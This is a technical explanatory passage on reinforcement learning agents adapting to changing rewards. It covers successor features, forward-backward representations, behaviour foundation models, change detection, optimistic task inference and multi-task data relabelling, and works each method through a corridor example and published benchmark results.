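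The researchers also let the agent learn a specialised policy for each new task and add it to the stored set. This made almost no difference when all the rewards were positive, but when some were negative, the agent chose the new policy more and more often and eventually did better than with the old policies alone.

### Rewards that the features miss

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to two limits of successor features. Someone has to define the features in advance, and those features may miss important aspects of the environment. Successor features also do not directly give the best policy for an arbitrary new reward. The next section covers methods that address the second limit by learning policies for every task vector.

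For the first limit, Barreto and colleagues extended the guarantee in 2018 to any reward function in the same environment. Let $r$ be the true reward and $r_i$ an approximation that the features can express. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|r - r_i\|_\infty + \min_j \|r_i - r_j\|_\infty + \epsilon\Big)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference for any state and action. The first term measures how much of the reward the features miss, and the second how far the approximation is from the nearest task with a stored policy.

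Suppose that in task B the agent also receives 0.5 each time it steps into cell 3. Neither exit feature can represent this reward. The best plan from cell 3 is now to pace between cells 3 and 4 forever, which gives a return of 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.37. An agent that approximates the new reward by task B's original reward still walks to the right exit, for a return of 1.62. Its loss of 0.75 is well within the bound of 2 × 0.5/0.1 = 10, but it cannot learn about the extra reward through more practice with the same features.

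The 2018 paper also gives a way to obtain features without designing them, by using the rewards of earlier tasks. In the corridor, the two features can be the rewards of tasks A and B. A new task that gives a reward of 3 on the left and 2 on the right is then two thirds of task A plus one third of task B. A policy's successor features are its ordinary values in the two old tasks. Always walking left from cell 3 has a value of 3.24 in A and 0.81 in B, so its value in the new task is 2/3 × 3.24 + 1/3 × 0.81 = 2.43.

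In the three-dimensional room, the researchers tried a set of basic tasks that always gave the third and fourth types of object the same reward, so the agent could not represent a difference between them. This hurt performance on some tasks that rewarded the two types differently, but the effect was generally small.

### Training more accurate predictions

Neural networks learn successor features only approximately, and the usual training method can make learning unstable. As in Q-learning, the target for each prediction includes the network's own prediction for the next state. The standard update, called a semi-gradient, treats that target as fixed even though it changes with the network. Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026), in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the full gradient, which accounts for how each change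 to the network affects both the prediction and the target.

They trained agents on four to eight tasks in sequence, then tested each agent on all of them. The ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) was a single network for all tasks, while the agents with successor features kept one network per task. The table gives the average return per episode over three runs:

| Environment | DQN | Successor features, semi-gradient | Successor features, full gradient |
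|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.03 | 0.41 | 3.38 |
| Robot arm | 33.92 | 38.68 | 71.71 |
| Small maze | 18.98 | 23.82 | 29.54 |
| Medium maze | 10.87 | 21.00 | 27.10 |
| Large maze | 15.01 | 19.54 | 27.24 |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, because DQN had no way to store its old policies and forgot them. At the end of training, the full-gradient networks' squared error in the Bellman equation for $\psi$ was also between 5 and 46 times smaller than that of the semi-gradient networks.

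When the dynamics are random, the same action can lead to several next states. No single prediction can then match all the targets, and the squared error includes their variance as well as the network's mistakes. Shrirao and colleagues show that averaging the target over $N$ next states divides this extra term by $N$. In a version of the four rooms where one action in five was random, averaging over five next states raised the return from 2.92 to 3.79. For the robot arm, the agent had to draw the extra next states from the simulator, which a physical robot could not do.

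Storing many policies also increases computing time. In the small maze, with eight tasks, each training step took about four times as long as with DQN because the agent had to evaluate every stored policy. Using the full gradient added almost nothing to this time.

### When old policies mislead

Reusing old knowledge sometimes makes an agent perform worse than learning from scratch, which researchers call negative transfer. In the large maze, the agent with semi-gradient successor features collected about 54,600 in total reward during training, compared with 58,900 for DQN. This difference is smaller than the variation between the agent's three runs, so it may be due to chance. With the full gradient, the agent collected about 61,900.

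By the first theorem, at a discount of 0.9, an error of $\epsilon$ in the estimated values can lower the agent's return by up to $20\epsilon$. A single wrong estimate can make the combined policy worse than every policy it draws on. Suppose the corridor agent has stored both policies and faces task B, but its estimate for stepping left from cell 3 under the always-left policy is 1.70 instead of 0.81. That is higher than the 1.62 for stepping right, so it goes left. In cell 2 its estimates are correct, so it steps back to the right. The agent moves back and forth between the two cells and earns nothing, although either stored policy would have taken it to an exit.

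Each additional policy gives the agent another chance to find a useful action, but it also adds estimates that may be too high. Because the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate across all policies, one overestimate can lead it to the wrong action even if every other estimate is accurate.

*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) points out that the method assumes fixed dynamics and a single decision maker. If someone blocks the passage between cells 4 and 5, the always-right policy's successor features still predict that the agent will reach the right exit. The agent would keep walking into the barrier until it relearned those features. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski and Jonsson (2026) extend the guarantee to tasks with different dynamics by adding a loss that grows with the difference. When the dynamics are the same, their guarantee reduces to the usual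 one.

The second premise fails when several agents share an environment and each chooses among its own stored policies. An agent's successor features depend on how the others behaved while it was learning. If a new reward leads all the agents to switch policies at once, each agent's predictions can be wrong even though the physical environment has not changed.

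## Preparing for many rewards and inferring the current one

An agent with a few stored policies depends on one of them suiting the next reward. It can instead train a family of policies before it has any task, one for every reward it might face. Adapting to a new reward then takes almost no learning, as long as the agent can tell which reward now applies.

### One network for a range of tasks

A universal value function takes the goal, usually a state to reach, as an extra input. A single network learns $V(s,g)$, the value of state $s$ when the goal is $g$, for all the goals, so when the goal changes, the agent only has to change the input $g$. Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed this kind of network in 2015.

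Many rewards don't simply specify a single state to reach. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, point out that an agent trained to reach single states has not learned to reach the nearer of two goals, or to reach one goal while avoiding certain places.

Universal successor features, which Diana Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2018, cover every reward that is a weighted sum of given features $\phi$. The network takes a task vector $z$ as an input and learns the successor features of a policy $\pi_z$, which is itself trained to be the best one for $z$:

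$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a\ \psi(s,a,z) \cdot z$$

In the corridor, an agent that had stored only the always-left policy kept walking left from cell 3 in task B. An agent with universal successor features has already trained on task vectors like (1, 2), so it has a policy that walks right. But someone still has to supply the features, and an agent that should be able to reach any state needs one feature per state.

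### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier's method learns the features as well. For a policy $\pi$, let $M^\pi$ be its successor representation, with state-action pairs in place of states. The action values for any reward are then $Q^\pi_r = M^\pi r$. Touati and Ollivier look for two sets of vectors, $F$ and $B$, whose products give this table for every policy in the family:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') = F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s',a'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z) \cdot z$$

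$F$, the forward representation, describes where the agent will go from $(s,a)$ under $\pi_z$. $B$, the backward representation, describes how the agent can get to $(s',a')$. Once a reward function $r$ is known, the agent computes

$$z_r = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, B(s,a)$$

and follows $\pi_{z_r}$. This policy is optimal. Its action values under $r$ are $F(s,a,z_r) \cdot z_r$, and by definition it always picks the action for which that product is highest. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own action values satisfies the Bellman equation.

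If only the exits of the corridor can give rewards, two numbers per vector are enough. $B$ is (1, 0) for the step through the left exit and (0, 1) for the step through the right one, so $z_r$ is (4, 2) in task A and (1, 2) in task B. With $z = (4,2)$, the forward vector for stepping left from cell 3 is (0.81, 0), which gives a value of 3.24. With $z = (1,2)$, the forward vector for the same step is (0, 0.66), because the agent then turns round and walks to the right exit under the policy for that $z$. This gives a value of 1.31, which is lower than the 1.62 for stepping right immediately. The agent can learn the forward vectors before it faces either task.

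In a large environment the agent cannot sum over all states, so it uses a dataset. $F \cdot B$ then approximates the number of visits divided by how common the state-action pair is in the data, and $z_r$ becomes the average of $r(s,a)B(s,a)$ over the data.

The training loop uses no rewards:

1. The agent draws a random $z$, follows $\pi_z$ with some random actions mixed in, and stores the steps.
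2. It draws a batch of stored steps $(s,a,s')$, an independent batch of state-action pairs $(s^+,a^+)$, and a batch of new random values of $z$.
3. It adjusts $F$ and $B$ to reduce the loss

$$\big(F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s^+,a^+) - \gamma\, \bar F(s',a',z) \cdot \bar B(s^+,a^+)\big)^2 - 2\,F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s,a)$$

4. It applies a penalty that keeps the components of $B$ distinct from one another, then updates $\bar F$ and $\bar B$, which are slow-moving copies of the two networks.

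Here $a'$ is the action that $\pi_z$ takes in $s'$. The first term of the loss is a Bellman error for visits instead of rewards, since the visits that follow $(s,a)$ should match the discounted visits that follow the next step. The second term accounts for the agent's current visit.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. With vectors of about 100 numbers, it matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. Without more training, it could also reach a goal while avoiding forbidden places, or go to the nearer of two goals. For the first task, they subtracted a multiple of the forbidden places' backward vectors from the goal's vector. For the second, they added the two goals' vectors.

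### How much a short vector can hold

The number of dimensions an agent needs depends on which rewards it should be ready for. In an example from Touati and Ollivier, the agent is on a ring of positions and can step either way or stay put. Two dimensions are enough for it to reach every position, because $F$ and $B$ can place the positions around a circle like the hours on a clock. The score for moving to position $p$ when the goal is $g$ is the cosine of the angle between them. With 12 positions, if the agent is at 3 and the goal is 7, moving to 4 scores 0, staying scores −0.5 and moving to 2 scores −0.87, so the agent moves towards the goal.

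Preparing for every possible reward on the same ring takes far more dimensions. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is 36 here. With fewer, some rewards always produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal values. In continuous environments, no finite number is enough. The method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero, and Touati and Ollivier expect it to lose mainly fine local detail. In their grid maze, an agent using a 25-dimensional representation often stopped right next to its goal.

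Training may also fail to converge. The policies depend on $F$, and $F$ must predict the visits those same policies make. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard convergence proof for value learning does not apply to this loop, and whether the method converges is unknown. In an environment with three states and three actions, the method still had clear errors after 100,000 updates.

Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the visits of one fixed policy, the one that collected the data. For a new reward, the agent then picks the action with the highest value under that policy. In the three-state environment its errors fell below one in ten million. They also compared the two methods on larger problems, using the same networks and settings where possible:

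| Environment | Original method | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah robot | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

Over all ten environments, one-step FB scored about 1.4 times as high as the original, but it improves the policy only once. Suppose the corridor data come from an agent that steps left or right at random. In task B, one-step FB would choose the correct direction from cells 3, 4 and 5, but it would go left from cells 1 and 2. In cell 2, it would value a step left at 0.74 and a step right at 0.70, because a random walker rarely reaches the far exit.

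### Behaviour foundation models

Researchers call a pretrained agent of this kind a behaviour foundation model. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, define it as an agent that trains on reward-free data and can then produce approximately optimal policies for a large class of reward functions without further learning or planning.

The largest test so far involves a simulated human body with 69 control inputs. Random exploration helps little there because the body mostly falls over. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines forward-backward training with about 29 hours of recorded human movement. A separate network is trained to distinguish the recordings from the agent's own movements, and each policy gets a bonus for movements that it misclassifies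 as recordings. The resulting model, Meta Motivo, can follow a recorded movement, take up a pose or pursue a reward.

On 45 reward functions, Meta Motivo achieved on average 61% of the score of TD3, a standard method trained from scratch on each one. It needed about 12 seconds per task, mostly to calculate the new rewards of stored states. Planning with a perfect simulator scored about 18% higher than Meta Motivo but took at least half an hour for each ten-second episode. A larger version of the model, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, reached 72% of the TD3 score.

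A higher score did not always mean better behavior. Human judges found that Meta Motivo and TD3 completed the reward tasks about equally often, but rated Meta Motivo's movements as more human-like in 83% of cases. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model performs poorly on tasks unlike the recordings, such as moving along the ground. It receives no information about its surroundings, so it cannot handle objects or navigate.

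Sikchi and colleagues give two reasons pretrained policies fall short. The agent approximates the new reward with its features and loses whatever the features can't express, as with the bonus in cell 3 of the corridor. The data may also contain few of the states that the new reward values. However, they found that the family often contains a better policy than the one the agent picks. The search for it adjusts only $z$, which has at most a few hundred numbers, while the policy network has millions.

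ReLA and LoLA are two ways to search for a better $z$. ReLA trains a small extra network to predict the part of the return that the features miss, then moves $z$ in the direction that raises the total predicted return. LoLA tries several values of $z$ near the current one, runs each for a fixed number of steps, adds the model's estimate of the return after that, and shifts $z$ towards the values that did best. Across 64 tasks, these methods improved on the initial policies by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes. LoLA also avoided the drop in performance that often occurs when a pretrained agent starts learning again, but it needs a simulator that can return to earlier states.

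### Noticing that the reward has changed

If a designer announces a switch and supplies the new reward function, the agent can compute a new $z$ immediately. If the designer announces the switch but not the function, the agent can at least treat its old reward data as out of date. If the designer doesn't announce the switch, the agent's only evidence of it is the rewards it receives.

One common approach is to watch for a lasting fall in reward. de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, use the Page–Hinkley test. After each episode, the agent compares its total reward $R_i$ with the running mean $\bar R_i$ and adds up the shortfalls, minus a small allowance $\delta$:

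$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \big(\bar R_i - R_i - \delta\big)$$

It raises an alarm when $m_t$ has risen more than a threshold $H$ above its lowest value so far.

The choice of $H$ sets the balance between false alarms and delay. Suppose an agent in the corridor always takes the left exit, whose reward has a mean of 4 in task A and 1 in task B, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 2. With $\delta = 0.5$ and a well-estimated mean, a standard approximation gives these averages:

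| Threshold $H$ | Delay after the switch to B | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 episodes | 27 episodes |
| 10 | 5 episodes | 140 episodes |
| 20 | 9 episodes | 2,100 episodes |

The detection delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially, so a somewhat slower detector can raise far fewer false alarms. Because of the allowance, the test is not designed to detect a fall smaller than $\delta$.

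The harm from a false alarm depends on how the agent responds. MORPHIN, a Q-learning agent built by de la Rosa and colleagues, keeps its table of values but goes back to choosing actions at random, then gradually reduces the randomness. It also learns faster when its predictions are far off. In a 9 by 9 grid, they swapped the goal between opposite corners every 300 episodes. After the first three swaps, MORPHIN needed 136, 175 and 168 episodes to converge. Ordinary Q-learning needed 256 after the first swap and did not converge after the other two. A false alarm would have put a well-trained MORPHIN agent through the same random phase unnecessarily.

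The detector also missed a change. In a traffic-light simulation, MORPHIN noticed when traffic became heavier but not when it later became lighter, because the new rewards fell within the range it had already seen. (There the dynamics changed as well.)

### Rewards in places the agent no longer visits

No threshold helps if the reward changes somewhere the agent never goes, as when the corridor switches from task B to task A while the agent keeps walking right.

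*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) shows the same problem in grid mazes. Lava at first gave a penalty and ended the episode, then became safe to cross, which opened a shortcut. Agents found the shortcut with some exploration methods but never with others, and in a related experiment DreamerV2 never found it. The change also affected the dynamics, since lava no longer ended the episode, but a reward-only change poses the same difficulty, because an agent that has learned to avoid a place gets no evidence that the place has improved.

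The agent can deliberately check. In task B, a walk from cell 3 to the left exit costs the agent 1.62 − 0.81 = 0.81 compared with its usual route. If the task has switched to A, each episode before the agent finds out costs it 3.24 − 1.62 = 1.62. Suppose the switch happens with probability $h$ in each episode and the agent checks every $n$ episodes. It will be about $n/2$ episodes late on average, so its expected loss per episode is roughly

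$$\frac{0.81}{n} + 0.81\,h\,n$$

which is smallest at $n = 1/\sqrt{h}$. If a switch happens about once in 100 episodes, the agent should check every 10 episodes, and if it happens once in 10,000, every 100. By comparison, the agent that took a random direction on one step in ten reached the left exit about once in 6,860 episodes. The calculation assumes that the agent knows which place to check. In a large environment there may be thousands of candidates.

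### Estimating the task vector

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the agent can estimate the weights by regressing the observed rewards on those features. It can then use the weights to predict rewards in places it has not visited since the reward changed.

Suppose a robot delivers fruit and receives a reward of 4 for each apple and 2 for each pear. For four days it makes two deliveries a day, one apple and one pear, and correctly estimates the weights as (4, 2). The reward for an apple then drops to 1 without notice. Over the next four days, the robot makes one delivery a day with an apple and a pear together, and receives 3 each time instead of 6. On the ninth day it delivers a single apple and receives 1.

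Ordinary least squares gives all the data equal weight. An alternative is to multiply the weight of all old data by a factor $\rho$ every day. The estimates for the apple and the pear are then:

| | After day 4 | After day 8 | After day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | (4, 2) | (3.00, 1.00) | (2.71, 1.14) |
| $\rho = 0.8$ | (4, 2) | (2.75, 0.75) | (2.09, 1.22) |
| $\rho = 0.5$ | (4, 2) | (2.55, 0.55) | (1.16, 1.85) |
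| True weights | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

After day 8, all three estimates for the pear are wrong, although its reward never changed. The mixed deliveries show that the total has dropped by 3 but not which fruit's reward fell, so the regression splits the drop between the two. With $\rho = 0.5$, the robot predicts the mixed delivery almost perfectly, at 3.09, but both weights are still wrong. One delivery of a single apple then corrects most of the error. It helps much less without discounting, because the four apples from the first days still count in full.

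Discounting also makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. If each reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a long-running average of one observation a day has an error of about 0.33 at $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.58 at $\rho = 0.5$. Without discounting, the error would shrink towards zero while the reward stayed the same.

### Optimistic task inference

The fruit example shows that what the agent does next determines what it learns about the reward. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) presents OpTI-BFM, a method for choosing what to do next when the agent has a pretrained family of policies. At each step, OpTI-BFM does the following:

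First, it estimates the task vector by regularized least squares from the features $\phi_i$ and rewards $r_i$ so far:

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top, \qquad \hat w = V^{-1} \sum_i \phi_i r_i$$

The matrix $V$ records how much evidence the agent has in each direction. Second, the agent forms a confidence region, which contains every task vector that is still plausible:

$$C = \big\{ w : (w - \hat w)^\top V (w - \hat w) \le \beta^2 \big\}$$

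This is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate, and it is narrow in the directions where the agent has a lot of evidence. Third, the agent chooses the policy that would earn the most if the most favourable task vector in the region were true. This is the policy input $z$ with the highest value of

$$\psi(s,z) \cdot \hat w + \beta \sqrt{\psi(s,z)^\top V^{-1} \psi(s,z)}$$

where $\psi(s,z)$ is the vector of successor features of $\pi_z$ from the current state. The first term is the expected return and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. The agent takes one action from the chosen policy, observes the reward and repeats the process. In practice, it draws 128 candidates for $z$ from an ellipsoid twice as wide as the confidence region and keeps the one with the highest score.

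Suppose that on day 9 the robot can deliver an apple, a pear or one of each. With $\rho = 0.5$ and no regularization, its confidence region is nearly six times as long in the direction it cannot resolve (apples worth more and pears less, or the reverse) as in the direction of the total. With $\beta = 1$, the scores are 2.55 + 2.10 = 4.64 for the apple, 0.55 + 2.10 = 2.64 for the pear and 3.09 + 0.72 = 3.81 for both. The robot delivers the apple, which shows what has changed. The next day the scores are about 2.1, 3.2 and 4.0, so it goes back to delivering both, which is the best choice. Without the bonus, it would also have delivered both on day 9 and learned nothing new about the individual weights.

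### The regret bound and its assumptions

Rupf and colleagues prove that the expected regret after $n$ episodes is at most of order $d\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. Regret here is the return lost compared with always following the policy for the true task vector.

The proof treats each episode as one choice in a bandit problem, because the expected return of $\pi_z$ is the unknown task vector multiplied by known successor features. As long as the true vector lies in the confidence region, the chosen policy's score is at least as high as the best achievable return, so the loss in an episode is at most the amount by which the score overestimates the policy's return. This overestimate depends on the width of the region in the direction the agent explored. Exploring a direction also narrows the region there, so the overestimate can't be large in the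 same direction many times. The sum of these widths grows like $\sqrt{dn}$ and $\beta$ has to grow like $\sqrt{d}$, so the bound on the total loss grows like $d\sqrt{n}$.

The bound requires four things:

- The successor features are exact, and each policy is optimal for its own task vector.
- The reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, plus random noise with a mean of zero.
- The agent finds the true maximum of the score.
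- The task vector and the features have bounded length.

The bound also covers only a version of the method that picks a new policy at the start of each episode, and it assumes that the task stays the same. If the first two conditions hold only approximately, the bound gains terms that grow at least in proportion to $n$, so the average loss per episode may not go to zero, however long the agent trains.

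### Benchmark results and drifting targets

Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM with a forward-backward model on three simulated robots with four tasks each. They compared it with the usual way of choosing $z$, which used the rewards of 50,000 stored states. OpTI-BFM started with no reward data and matched the usual method's performance within five episodes, or 5,000 steps. LoLA learned more slowly. It does not use the link between rewards and task vectors, and it had to start from a random $z$ in this comparison. The version of OpTI-BFM that changes policy only between episodes also learned more slowly, but it eventually reached the same level. OpTI-BFM takes about 3.6 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.8 for just running a policy.

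In one variant, the agent requests a reward only at steps where observing it would shrink the confidence region enough. On the easier tasks, this cut the number of rewards requested by more than a factor of ten without hurting performance. When Rupf and colleagues distorted the successor features, performance fell as the distortion grew, but only very large distortions made the method perform as badly as choosing policies at random.

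In one test of a changing reward, a walking robot had to track a target speed during a single episode of 30,000 steps. The target stayed fixed for the first 10,000 steps, then gradually rose in one task and fell in the other. Without discounting old data, the robot struggled to follow the target once it had settled on the initial speed. With moderate discounting, it tracked the target more closely. With too much discounting, the agent's uncertainty did not fall fast enough, and the agent could settle on poor behaviour. The experiment covers only gradual change, and an abrupt switch might call for a different discount.

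Discounting can also lead an optimistic agent to check places it has abandoned. As the old data lose weight, the corresponding part of $V$ shrinks and the bonus grows. Suppose the corridor agent discounts by 0.9 per episode, with $\lambda = 1$, and has long used the right exit in task B. Its optimistic estimate for the left exit rises towards $\beta$, while the estimate for the right exit stays at about $1.82 + 0.30\beta$. The agent will check the left exit again only if $\beta$ is above roughly 2.6. With a smaller $\beta$, it would miss a switch to task A, just as the Q-learning agent did.

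### Agents that adapt from recent history

Regression needs a reward that is linear in known features. Other agents learn how to infer the task through meta-learning, in which they train on many tasks so that they can learn new ones quickly. Some methods learn initial parameters that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task. Others use a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information from recent rewards to later actions, so the agent can change its behaviour without changing its parameters.

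In-context reinforcement learning also keeps the parameters fixed. A sequence model, usually a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), takes the recent states, actions and rewards as input and outputs the next action. In algorithm distillation, for example, the model trains on another agent's complete learning histories and learns to reproduce the improvement in them.

Run and Ding (2026) argue in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that a changing environment alters the role of this history. In a fixed task, a longer history usually gives the agent more evidence. After a reward switch, the agent needs to take different actions in response to the same observations, and the old rewards in its history favor the wrong actions. Those rewards may become useful again if the old task returns. The problem is much easier for an agent that can see a description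 of the current task than for one that has to work out when a hidden switch occurred.

How much an agent relies on its history depends on what it saw in training. An idealized agent in the corridor, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose it knows that the left exit gives an average reward of 4 in task A and 1 in task B, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the right exit gives 2 in both. It goes left as long as it assigns task A a probability above one third. It has visited the left exit 100 times in task A when the task switches to B. For simplicity, suppose every reward it sees equals the mean for the current task.

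| What the agent assumes | Further visits to the left exit before it goes right |
|---|---|
| The task never changes | 102 |
| The task never changes, but it sees only its last 20 visits | 11 |
| The task switches in about 1 episode in 100 | 8 |

Each reward of 4 multiplies the odds of task A by $e^{0.5}$, and each reward of 1 divides them by the same factor. An agent that assumes a fixed task therefore adapts only after the contrary evidence slightly exceeds all the evidence it had collected before, so it adapts more slowly the longer it has been successful. A short memory limits the delay but makes the agent's estimates noisier in a stable task. The agent that expects switches never becomes as certain. It also returns to the left exit after four episodes on the right, because by then it assigns a high enough probability to another switch.

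A network trained only on tasks that stay fixed gets no training signal for the third behaviour. Measured results on reward switches are scarce. Run and Ding note that many evaluations only test whether an agent can handle new tasks or improves with a longer history, and neither test shows whether it recovers when the reward changes partway through. They recommend measuring recovery after a switch, dynamic regret, and how much harm outdated history does to the agent. Even task-inferring Dreamer agents had trouble with drastic changes of target speed, which suggests that recovery is not automatic.

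## Training on many rewards at once

If a designer knows in advance which rewards an agent will face, the agent can train on all of them together. In multi-task reinforcement learning, one network receives the state and a task label, and outputs a policy or action values for that task. In the corridor, it would learn $Q(s,a,\text{A})$ and $Q(s,a,\text{B})$ with the same parameters. Training aims to maximize the average return across tasks. When the task switches, the agent needs only the new label.

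The task label may be a goal, a list of zeros with a 1 in the task's position, or a short vector that the network learns during training. The agent here trains on a fixed list of tasks, unlike behaviour foundation models, which prepare an agent for arbitrary rewards.

### Reusing a step under another reward

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks that differ only in reward. A step recorded in one task is then valid evidence for every other task, once the agent has recomputed the reward. Suppose the corridor agent leaves by the left exit in task A. It can store the step twice:

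$$(1,\ \text{left},\ 4,\ \text{exit},\ \text{A}) \;\longrightarrow\; (1,\ \text{left},\ 1,\ \text{exit},\ \text{B})$$

Each recorded step lists the cell, the action, the reward, the next state and the task. Relabelling copies a step and replaces its task and reward with those of another task, so the agent can learn what the left exit is worth in task B without having acted in task B. This requires a reward function that the agent can compute for any step and an off-policy learning method, such as Q-learning, which can learn from steps another policy recorded. If the tasks differed in their dynamics, the next state in the relabelled step could be wrong.

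Hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, relabels past episodes with different goals. If a robot pushes a block to the wrong spot, the episode is a failure, but it would have been a success if the goal had been the spot where the block ended up. The agent therefore stores the steps again with that spot as the goal.

With more general rewards, it is less obvious which task an episode suits. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) describes a method that draws candidate tasks and picks the one in which the new episode ranks highest among recent episodes. For example, if the corridor agent has mostly walked left and then walks straight from cell 3 to the right exit, that walk is worth 1.62 in both tasks. It ranks near the bottom in task A and at the top in task B, so the agent relabels it for B. Ranking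 avoids a problem with picking the task with the highest return, which is that the choice would depend on the scale of the rewards. If a designer doubled both rewards in task A, the walk would be worth 3.24 there, and the agent would relabel it for A even though right is the wrong direction in that task. Li and colleagues found that ranking episodes gave better final performance than other relabelling methods, with as little as a fifth of the experience.

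### Seven robots and twelve tasks

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) tried relabelling on seven real robot arms. Of the twelve tasks, one was to lift any object, seven were each to lift a particular object, and four were to place objects in different ways. After each attempt, a classifier used the final camera image to give every task a reward of 1 or 0, so one attempt could succeed at some tasks and fail at others.

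The researchers compared three rules for deciding which attempts should train which task. They used the same recorded data each time and gave every task an equal share of each training batch:

| Attempts used to train a task | Average success | Average for the six tasks with least data | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 55% | 42% | 16% |
| Those of all tasks | 35% | 21% | 2% |
| Those of tasks that need the same skill | 58% | 50% | 29% |

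The researchers grouped the tasks by hand into two skills, acquiring objects and manipulating them. Sharing data across all the tasks worked worse than not sharing it. Sharing data within a skill raised the overall average by only three points, but it helped much more for tasks with little data.

A correctly relabelled attempt can still be unhelpful. An attempt to put food on a plate counts as a failed attempt to lift a carrot, but it shows little about how lifting a carrot goes wrong. When a task receives huge numbers of such failures, training uses fewer of the more informative failures from attempts at the task itself. Kalashnikov and colleagues call this dilution.

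Failures from closely related tasks can be valuable, though. A policy trained only to lift a toy sausage, on 12,000 successes and 4,600 failures, succeeded in 3% of attempts. The twelve-task policy trained on the same successes along with relabelled failures from other tasks, and succeeded in 39%. Many of those failures were good grasps of the wrong object, which is exactly what a sausage-lifting robot has to avoid. (The second policy also shared its network with eleven other tasks, so the extra failures may not account for the whole gain.)

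### Shared data and offline learning

Offline learners have a further reason to be careful. They cannot test actions that the data lack, so most offline methods keep the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset. Yu and colleagues write this as maximizing

$$J(\pi) - \alpha\, D(\pi, \pi_\beta)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour in the data, $D$ measures how far the new policy departs from it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding relabelled data changes $\pi_\beta$, and the learned policy moves with it.

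Suppose the corridor agent has ten episodes from task B, all of which walk right from cell 3, and adds 90 episodes from task A that walk left, correctly relabelled with task B's rewards. The agent chooses a direction in cell 3 and keeps walking that way. With relative entropy as the distance and $\alpha = 1$, its odds of going right are the odds in the data, 1 to 9, multiplied by $e^{1.62-0.81} = 2.25$. It therefore goes right only 20% of the time, whereas it always went right with the original ten episodes alone.

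Yu and colleagues saw both benefit and harm in a simulated walking robot that had to run forward, run backward and jump:

| Data for the three tasks | Average return, no sharing | Average return, all data shared |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings from early training | 1,300 | 1,113 |
| Recordings of mediocre policies | 285 | 748 |
| Expert jumps, weaker data for running | 927 | 781 |

In the last case, the robot had 5,000 expert steps of jumping. Sharing added about 141,000 steps of weaker running, and the return for jumping fell from 1,575 to 885. Sharing could do less harm to a robot that had only mediocre jumps to learn from. Sharing widened the gap between the learned policy and the data in all three cases, including the one where it helped, so the gap alone does not predict harm.

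Their remedy, conservative data sharing, relabels a step for a task only if the step's estimated value in that task is higher than the average in the task's own data. The estimates are deliberately low for actions that are rare in the data. In the corridor, the steps in the task B episodes are worth 1.62, 1.80 and 2.00, or 1.81 on average. The steps from task A are worth at most 1.31 in task B, so the agent would leave them out. The rule is crude because it would also reject a step right from cell 2, which is worth 1.46 and is the best action there. Across several sets of simulated tasks, the method did 17.5% better on average than the next best method for each set.

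### Filling in missing rewards with zero

Recomputing the reward sometimes takes a lot of work, for instance when a person has to judge every recording. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline agent can often do well if every unlabelled step gets the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero.

The corridor shows why such false labels can be harmless. Suppose half of the recorded exits on each side in task A are missing their reward labels. With zeros filled in, the left exit gives 2 on average and the right exit gives 1. Both payoffs are halved, so the best policy stays the same. But if three quarters of the left exits are missing their labels and none of the right exits are, the averages are 1 and 2. These are the payoffs of task B, so the agent learns to take the right exit when it should take the left.

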